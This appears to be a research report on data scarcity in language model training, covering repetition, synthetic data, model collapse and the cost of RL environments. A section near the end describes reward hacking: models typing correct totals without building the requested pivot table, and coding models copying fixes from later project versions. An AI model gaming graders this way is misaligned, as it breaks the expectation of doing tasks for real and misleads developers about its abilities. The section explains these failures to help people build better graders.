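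The saving also takes a great deal of compute. If each of the five models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's rule of thumb for ensembles implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, around 11,000 times the compute for a compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens. Under the square-root rule, a developer with plenty of text would use that much extra compute to train on about 100 times the data.

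An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every model in it has to run for each prediction. Distillation avoids this by training a single smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger model or an ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The best single model of that size trained directly had a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.36 for the student. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the compute to run. Even a student whose teacher was one model of its own size reached about 3.43. The next section covers whether model-written text helps more generally.

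The approach also worked on specialised data, though the reported data saving is probably too high. The team gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold data saving. But the 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier paper, and the team found that smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might have improved the larger run too.

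### Why the Chinchilla formula fails

In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited data doesn't depend on model size, so it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. That can't be right when data is scarce and models train on it many times. A very small model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens, so the extra text hardly helps it, whereas a large model can use the extra text.

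Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. They tuned the settings for each combination and found that extra text did lower the loss more for larger models. They proposed a new formula, SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The terms for model size and data now sit inside the same bracket. If the model is far too small for the data, the model-size term dominates and more text makes little difference. If the data is far too limited for the model, the data term dominates and more parameters make little difference. The constant ρ sets how sharp the transition is between the two cases.

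The team fitted several formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the results of the runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues' version. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results best.

Using the fitted constants for frontier models would be a mistake. For an infinitely large model, they give a loss of 0.306 + 2.249 × U^−0.125, where U is apparently in billions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, the loss is about 0.84, far below the minimum of about 1.8 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The two studies used different text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

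### Telling which resource is in short supply

SoftQ gives the best loss a developer can reach after tuning everything, including the number of epochs, but it doesn't show how much a few more epochs would help. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) address this with a compute-data scaling law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, with repetition and with paraphrased text.

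For repetition, their law keeps Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data but lets R* vary:

R* = e^10.93 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

The total power of N in this formula is almost zero, so R* depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset. Ten times as much distinct text cuts R* by a factor of about 2.6. The table applies the formula to models with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Distinct tokens | Parameters | Worth of four epochs | Ceiling with unlimited epochs |
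|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 100 million | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 12 billion | 600 million | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 60 billion | 3 billion | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last three rows go beyond the sizes the team tested. Within that range, the evidence that R* varies is good, since assuming a constant R* made prediction errors about 40% larger. Weak regularization is unlikely to explain the decline, because the team tuned weight decay and tried values up to 1.6.

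The law divides training into three regimes, according to what would lower the loss further. With the published constants, a 600-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.71 after one pass over 12 billion tokens. Repeating those tokens without limit would lower it to 2.36, and unlimited fresh text would lower it to 2.02.

- Between 2.71 and 2.36 the model is compute-bound, because more epochs on the same text still help.
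- Between 2.36 and 2.02 it is data-bound, because only fresh text helps.
- At 2.02 it is model-bound, because only a larger model helps.

As datasets and models grow, the compute-bound range shrinks. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 1.4 trillion tokens, the same constants imply that repeating the data without limit would lower the loss by only about 0.015. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a compute-optimal amount of data, and that larger models should train for fewer epochs.

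### More epochs or a larger model

In Qin and colleagues' law, extra epochs eventually become useless but never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues wanted a formula that could also show the loss rising. In the simplest version of their prescriptive law, repeated tokens count in full as data, but repetition adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the dataset. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fitted value of P is 0.023.

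For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens, going from one epoch to eight cuts the data penalty from 1.41 to 0.58 and adds an overfitting penalty of 0.20, so it is clearly worthwhile. Going from eight epochs to 16 cuts the data penalty by a further 0.15 but adds 0.23 to the overfitting penalty, so the loss rises. The loss is lowest at eight or nine epochs.

With a weight decay of 1.0, P falls by about 70%, to 0.007, and the best number of epochs rises to about 15. But strong weight decay makes a model worse when it trains on each text only once, which may be why developers have kept to 0.1. With 250 million distinct tokens, the law predicts that the stronger setting gives better results above about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, and the team's test runs roughly confirmed this.

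This formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the team's runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula with a constant R*. Versions with more constants did better still.

The two approaches lead to opposite advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended adding epochs faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues spent 2 × 10^19 FLOP on 500 million distinct tokens in three ways:

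| Source of the advice | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

They traced the disagreement to the constants for single-epoch training that Muennighoff and colleagues had used. Those constants came from another team's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs. Refitted constants explained 99%, and the older formula then also favored larger models.

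This settles the question for small datasets but not for large ones. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their advice directly, with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Their recommended model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula gives and reached a lower loss. That run used over 400 times the compute of the test in the table, and neither team compared its recommendation with the other's at that scale.

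### Diffusion language models

Some researchers hoped a different type of model would make better use of scarce text. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model rarely gets exactly the same task twice. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on limited data with enough compute.

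Most of this advantage seems to come from weak regularization in the autoregressive models. Regularization is the general name for techniques that limit overfitting, such as weight decay. The original comparison used a weight decay of 0.1 for both types. Xu and colleagues repeated it with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Diffusion loss | Autoregressive loss |
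|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Tuned, much stronger | 3.48 | 3.42 |

The autoregressive model's small lead in the second row doesn't show that it is better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. The two types were also about equal at the other sizes the team tried. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly found that autoregressive models can match the data efficiency of diffusion models with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. It attributes diffusion models' data efficiency mainly to the random hiding of tokens.

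Hiding tokens can still help a well-regularized autoregressive model a little. In Xu and colleagues' masked-input regularization, the model trains on each passage both intact and with some tokens hidden, and predicts the next token in both cases. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. For datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, the team estimates that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. The improvement on practical tests is less clear. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%, so neither model could do the task well.

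### From millions of tokens to trillions

The main weakness of all this evidence is its small scale. Frontier developers train on tens of trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens in their main experiments, Xu and colleagues 400 million, Lovelace and colleagues 6 billion, and Qin and colleagues 30 billion. Even Muennighoff and colleagues' largest datasets held fewer than 200 billion. The largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues report being trained on repeated data is Galactica, with 120 billion parameters. It kept improving through 4.25 epochs, but nobody trained a matching model on fresh text.

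The studies also disagree about what happens as datasets grow. Kim and colleagues predict that their roughly fivefold saving will persist, because the loss under all their recipes falls at a similar rate as data increases. But they tested only four dataset sizes, the largest eight times the smallest, and their floors are extrapolated. Qin and colleagues covered a thousandfold range of dataset sizes and found that the benefit of repetition shrinks as datasets grow. Their result deserves more weight on repetition, but they didn't test ensembles, whose benefit could last better. Theory doesn't settle the question either, though Qin and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, titled *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*.

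Extrapolation is also harder because the loss at a given number of epochs depends heavily on training settings such as weight decay. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of search models, recommends fitting scaling laws to the lowest loss each run reaches, which varies much less with the settings than the full training curve does.

These disagreements affect the date when public text runs out less than it might seem, because demand grows so fast. The central estimate of early 2028 is based on multiplying the 100 trillion distinct tokens by about 3.9. The table shows how other multipliers would change that date if demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

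| Assumption | Multiplier | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' law, extrapolated | 1.1 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' ceiling | 16.4 | About 1.6 years later |
| Kim and colleagues' full saving, on top of 3.9 | 20 | About 1.9 years later |

The two later dates are unrealistic for the full stock of text because they need far too much compute. A single compute-optimal pass over 100 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Using 11,000 times as much, as Kim and colleagues did for their ensemble on a small dataset, would take more than 10^31 FLOP. Even if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it won't reach that level for nearly eight years. For frontier pretraining, a multiplier between 1.1 and 4 seems reasonable, though 4 is optimistic.

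The experiments are a much better guide for small datasets. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection for text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves roughly 100 million tokens. Many specialised fields have similarly little text. A developer working with such data can use the tested recipes at close to the scale of the experiments, and can pay for thousands of times the compute of a single pass. Extra compute is therefore most useful for small collections, though it can't supply facts or skills that are missing from them.

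## Judging when synthetic data can replace human data

Developers already train models on huge amounts of synthetic data, including about 10 trillion tokens for K2-Horizon. Producing it takes fairly little compute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 486-billion-token dataset that took about 14,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens, as much as the estimated stock of distinct usable web text, would take about 3 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.1 million for training gpt-oss-120b. A forecast depends on how much fresh human text those tokens can replace, which in turn depends on where their information comes from.

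### Three ways to make synthetic data

In rewriting, a developer picks web pages and prompts a language model to restate each one in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The developer then discards failed outputs and mixes the rest with ordinary text for training. The facts come from the original page, though the model sometimes adds knowledge or mistakes of its own.

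A model can also write new documents without a source text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters, averaging 450 tokens each, about random keywords from web pages. The facts in such documents come from the generator's training data. A student model can therefore learn a lot from them if the generator trained on much more text than the student did, but they contain no new facts for the student if both trained on the same text.

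Training on checked attempts requires a set of tasks and an automatic way to grade answers. The model tries each task many times, and a checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The developer trains the model on the accepted attempts, or uses the verdicts as rewards in RL, then repeats the process with the improved model. The new information comes from the checker, which might apply the rules of logic or run a program's tests. If the model solves a task with probability p, an acceptance carries log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for a task it solves half the time and 7 bits for one it solves once in 128 attempts, but a task it never solves provides no accepted attempts to learn from.

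Processing a dataset can't add information about the world that produced it, according to a standard result in information theory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this result doesn't account for how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from the data. A proof follows from known axioms, but reading it is far easier than finding it. Rewriting text can likewise make its content easier for a model to learn, but it can't supply new facts, such as an unpublished measurement or the result of yesterday's election.

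### Model collapse and what prevents it

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output become steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained on no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance worsened only slightly.

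Rare material disappears first. Suppose a topic makes up a share q of a collection of M documents, and a model learns every topic's share perfectly, then writes M new documents. The chance that none of them covers the topic is (1 − q)^M. For a topic with one document in a collection of 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's documents, a topic that disappears can never return. The table shows approximate chances over several generations.

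| Documents on the topic, out of 1,000 | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Common material lasts much longer. In the same example, the chance that two randomly chosen documents cover different topics is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, so it takes about 700 generations to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise found that forgetting is slow in simple distributions with many samples. Real language models can lose rare text faster, because they learn imperfectly and often favor likely words when generating text. Shumailov and colleagues, for example, used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations.

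Collapse of this kind requires each dataset to replace the last, but on the web new text is added to the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases using language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The loss rose every generation when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. If data accumulated in the example above, the original document on the rare topic would stay in the collection, so the topic couldn't vanish.

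The team also proved this for linear regression. If data is replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. Accumulation worked less well in the team's experiments with images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

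Later work supports accumulation but finds exceptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, and that some models collapse despite it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies training that also uses newly collected human data each round, and derives how heavily that data must be weighted to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

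The main remaining dispute is partly about definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only for error that keeps rising, so a model could stop improving without collapsing in their sense. *Position* (2025) points out that when data accumulates, the error can stay bounded even as the human share falls towards zero.

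In a forecast of a data shortage, synthetic text counts as a substitute for human text only if it improves a model about as much as fresh human text would. Avoiding collapse shows only that synthetic text needn't ruin the model.

### How much synthetic text helps

Controlled pretraining studies have tested this in two ways. Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues had plenty of human text and tested whether adding synthetic text gave a better model for the same number of tokens. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) fixed the amount of human text, which is closer to a real shortage.

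| Study | Model size | Human text | Synthetic share | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | Plentiful, unfiltered | Best at about 30% | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Mainly 1.2 billion | Plentiful, filtered | Best at 60% to 80% | Average test score of 16.8, against 13.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 10 or 50 billion tokens | 37.5% or 12.5% | 42% or 48% of the gain from far more human text |
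| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million tokens | Best at roughly 75% to 90% | Worth 1.48 to 1.80 times the human text |

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was notably worse. Mixing either kind with ordinary text helped. Every mixture had a lower projected loss floor than web text alone, which counts against strong model collapse as a general prediction for a single round of training. The textbook results fit the collapse theories better. The best share of textbook text was often below 5% in small runs, and mixtures with too much of it did worse than web text alone.

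The fivefold to tenfold speedup overstates what a frontier developer could save. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so part of the benefit probably came from cleaning up bad pages. The speedup also leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes, and about as much for each token of the page it reads. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes only 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic, total compute per token rises by a factor of about 2.6, and the saving shrinks to between two and four times. The added compute matters much less if the student model is large or if many training runs reuse the text, but a forecaster should still count it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list synthetic data generation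 among the costs outside the final run.

Niklaus and colleagues found a higher best share, 60% to 80%, probably because they measured test scores instead of loss. They rewrote web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions with answers, all of which resemble test material. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Ordinary web text restored some of the lost ability.

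Rewriting may also make usable some pages that developers would otherwise discard. In one of Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a model trained half on rewritten low-quality pages and half on good pages scored 12.99, while one trained only on good pages scored 11.82. The stock estimate assumes that only about a fifth of web text is usable. If rewriting made all the rest usable, the stock would grow fivefold and the crossing date would come about 1.8 years later. The true gain must be much smaller, because the discarded text includes duplicates and spam.

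A larger generator doesn't seem to help much. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters, even when the student model had 6.2 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion was no better. Variety seems to matter more. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, one model perfectly followed the instructions for writing maths problems, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet students trained on its more varied text performed better.

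When human text is scarce, synthetic data helps modestly. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. The student model's loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text. More rewrites would probably have added little, since the loss was leveling off. The 32 rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens and helped as much as about 96 million new human tokens would have, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to replace one human token.

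Better use of the same source documents increased the gain. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadocument" worked as well as having 1.64 times as much human text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80. These gains were in addition to those from well-tuned repetition, and averaging several models improved the results further. If the gains held at frontier scale, they would delay the crossing date by about five to eight months.

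They may not hold, because the generator knew far more than the student. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the student had. Kim and colleagues give three reasons to think the student wasn't simply absorbing the generator's knowledge. A student five times larger gained even more. In earlier research, a model improved by training on its own rewrites. Image models of almost every size also benefit from training on simple alterations of their data, such as blurring, and rewriting may work similarly.

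Yang and colleagues avoided an outside teacher by training the generator on the same text as the student. They found pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents. With 10 billion tokens of human text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens, repeating the text gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Adding synthetic documents raised this by 2.3 percentage points, while using 200 billion tokens of human text raised it by 5.5.

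The gain was less impressive on ordinary text in the larger experiment, which used 50 billion tokens of human text and a budget of 1 trillion. On one collection of web text, synthetic data lowered perplexity by 0.02, compared with 0.12 for more human text. All the runs used the same training settings, so a repetition baseline with stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, but in only 1.8% of real documents.

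### Why checkable answers matter

Synthetic data is most reliable when a checker can reject mistakes before they enter the training set. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the model's success rate. If f is 5%, then 95% of accepted answers are correct on tasks the model solves half the time, but only 17% on tasks it solves 1% of the time. Hard tasks, which have the most to teach, therefore need an extremely accurate checker.

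Mathematics has a reliable checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program verifies every step, so f is practically zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had been given about 4,000 problems, which implies a success rate of roughly 9%. At that rate, if a checker let through 5% of failures, about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. About 45% of the papers included computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Those proofs are correct regardless of what wrote them, and they contain mathematics that was not in any human text.

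Even a perfect checker has limits. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. A model also produces far more accepted answers to easy tasks than to hard ones. In 100 attempts at each of two tasks, it might solve one 90 times and the other once. Training on all 91 answers would mostly reinforce what it could already do, so the developer has to limit the number of answers per task. Someone also has to supply the tasks, which can be expensive, as the next section explains.

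Many valuable tasks have no such checker. Nobody can quickly verify a business strategy, a legal argument or a long-term forecast. Developers can ask people to grade the answers, which is slow, or ask another model, which may share the first model's mistakes. It is also uncertain how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a checker. The success in mathematics is strong evidence that synthetic data can replace human data in areas with reliable checks, such as much of programming, but weaker evidence elsewhere.

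### Testing a claim that the shortage is over

A forecaster should first ask what the synthetic data was compared with. A convincing study limits the amount of human text and compares using synthetic data with training repeatedly on that same text, using well-tuned settings. If the developer could have used fresh human text instead, the result shows that synthetic text can be better than ordinary text, but not that it can make up for a shortage.

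The generator's own training data matters as much. When the generator trained on far more human text than the student, the result shows that a small developer can catch up by training on text from a larger developer's model. It is much weaker evidence about whether the largest developers can move ahead once they have used all the human text.

The next step is to convert the benefit into an equivalent number of fresh tokens. Synthetic data worth m times the existing human text delays the crossing by ln(m) ÷ ln(2.4) years. To end the shortage permanently, the gain would have to keep growing 2.4 times a year, as demand does, so a method that levels off after 32 rewrites would only delay it. Microsoft Research Asia found that synthetic data follows scaling laws, but gains that follow a scaling law can still level off.

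The choice of test can hide a remaining shortage of human data. Scores on question-answering tests may rise because the synthetic text has the same format as the tests, so a study should also report the model's loss on ordinary human text and its accuracy on rare facts. When the synthetic data consists of model attempts that a checker has accepted, the key results are how often the checker accepts wrong answers to hard tasks and whether the model improves on tasks that have no checker.

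Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing, and says that synthetic and multimodal data should make the data problem surmountable. Under the square-root rule, 1,000 times the compute needs about 32 times the data. Starting from 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's dataset, that means about 1,100 trillion tokens. The stock of public text is worth about 400 trillion with repetition, and Kim and colleagues' best method would raise this to 720 trillion if it worked at that scale. Images, video or checked attempts would have to supply the equivalent of the remaining 400 trillion or so. That is plausible given the estimates for video, but the total relies on the gain from Kim and colleagues' method, which researchers have measured only with 200 million tokens of human text.

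## Buying and making new training data

A model can practise a task only if someone has written the task and worked out how to grade it. The public web has few such tasks for most office work and rarely shows how people do the work, so developers have to buy this data from whoever holds it or pay people to produce it.

### Books, company records and experiments

Most of the world's useful data is not on the public internet, as the AI researcher Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026). Companies, universities, governments and private individuals hold this data. AI developers can license it, and DePue suggests they could also use their high valuations to buy datasets or whole companies.

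Printed books are one of the cheaper sources. Anthropic has scanned large numbers of them, which Judge Alsup's ruling permits when the copies are lawfully bought. About 8 million books contain a trillion tokens. Assuming each book costs $20 to buy and scan, the total is $160 million. But books mainly add quantity, since few show step by step how someone does a job.

Companies' records of their users' work can show this, but they are expensive. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions. A record of the complete process behind a piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). The article also describes the founder of a profitable app company who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice and was told to sell the app's data instead.

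Private code is valuable for a similar reason. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just to turn their code into training tasks (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, 2026).

Some data doesn't exist until someone runs an experiment. Kourabi and Patel describe Periodic Labs, a company building a large physical laboratory to use the results of real experiments as rewards in RL. Progress this way is slow and expensive because a single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

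### Paying experts

Developers also hire professionals to produce examples of good work, usually through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), but ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on these workers, mentions copywriting jobs from $45 an hour.

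The same report follows a worker on a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

A model can learn from the ideal answer by imitating it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The criteria, often called a rubric, let another model grade any number of new attempts, so they can be used for RL. Programming needed fewer rubrics because a computer can check whether code runs. For a financial analysis or an advertisement, developers pay experts to write the rubric.

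### What an RL environment contains

In a study published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel in which a model practises office tasks.

The environment is the copied spreadsheet program and the actions the model can take in it, such as clicking a menu or typing in a cell. A task consists of a prompt and a grader. The prompt might contain raw sales data and an instruction to make a pivot table (a summary that groups and totals rows) showing revenue by region. The grader is a program that compares the model's table with a reference solution and gives a score, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

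RL in such an environment can fill the data gap in Forethought's spreadsheet example, because the model's own successful attempts provide the missing record of how to build a spreadsheet.

One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up a project's files takes little work. Developers can also produce coding tasks automatically from existing software projects. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. Its creators kept changes that came with suitable tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it, and used those tests to grade solutions. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number but comparable to the 24,667 coding tasks DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model.

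Office work rarely comes with ready-made tests, so people have to write most of its graders by hand. Barber and Denain's interviewees still expected office work to be a major area of growth.

### Why some tasks teach nothing

A task is useful for RL only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Common RL algorithms, such as GRPO, compare a group of attempts at the same task. In simplified form, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score:

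signal for an attempt = its score − average score of the group

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the pivot table and 16 succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25, so each success has a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the successful actions more likely and the others less likely. If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the attempts the developer paid for.

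Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the true success rate is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64) and 92% in 128. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance in 64 attempts is only 6%, so most groups of 64 would be wasted.

A task the model never solves may become useful as the model improves, but it may also be impossible. One founder therefore wanted to include such a task only after another person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and replacing a task once its success rate reaches about 70%.

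### When a model games the grader

Graders can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the spreadsheet grader checks only whether the right totals appear in the right cells. The model could get full marks by working out the totals and typing them in without making a pivot table, and training would make that shortcut more likely. This is reward hacking, which interviewees consistently named as their top concern about quality. In coding tasks, models have looked up the fix in later versions of the project.

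As with any imperfect checker, the problem is worst on hard tasks, where most of the rewarded attempts may be cheats. A cheat can also spread to later models because developers reuse successful attempts as training examples.

A better spreadsheet grader could change some of the sales figures, refresh the table and check that the totals change too. But the model might find another shortcut, so developers have to test and revise graders many times.

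Even well-known tasks can have serious faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. Huxiu reports that a check of 138 of its tasks found real problems in 59.4%.

### Prices and quality control

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The usual range fits what experts earn, since a lawyer paid $400 an hour earns $2,000 in five hours.

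Environments cost more, but developers can reuse them. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace messaging service Slack, at around $300,000.

Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That seems reasonable if the seller could otherwise sell the same work to four or five developers. Exclusivity also stops competitors from training on the same tasks.

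The main limit on producing more tasks is quality control. According to one founder, finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, some contractors may have a language model do the writing. One researcher at an AI developer said many copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

Sellers can have poor incentives too. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully, and the other 95% was filler. Chinese developers now test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

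Another response is to employ experts full time, as Handshake AI does with about 800 people, which gives them more time to learn what a good task requires. Established suppliers also gain experience each time a developer finds a weakness in its model and asks for data to fix it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an industry count in which four US companies have more than 75% of the market for environments.

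### A budget for 10,000 tasks

Writing 10,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each costs $2 million to $20 million. If they are office tasks and each environment supports 200, the developer also needs 50 environments.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50 environments at $20,000 to $300,000 | $1 million | $15 million |
| Training compute at $2,400 a task | $24 million | $24 million |

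If the usual prices are for non-exclusive work, which the interviews don't make clear, exclusive rights could raise the cost of writing the tasks to $8–100 million.

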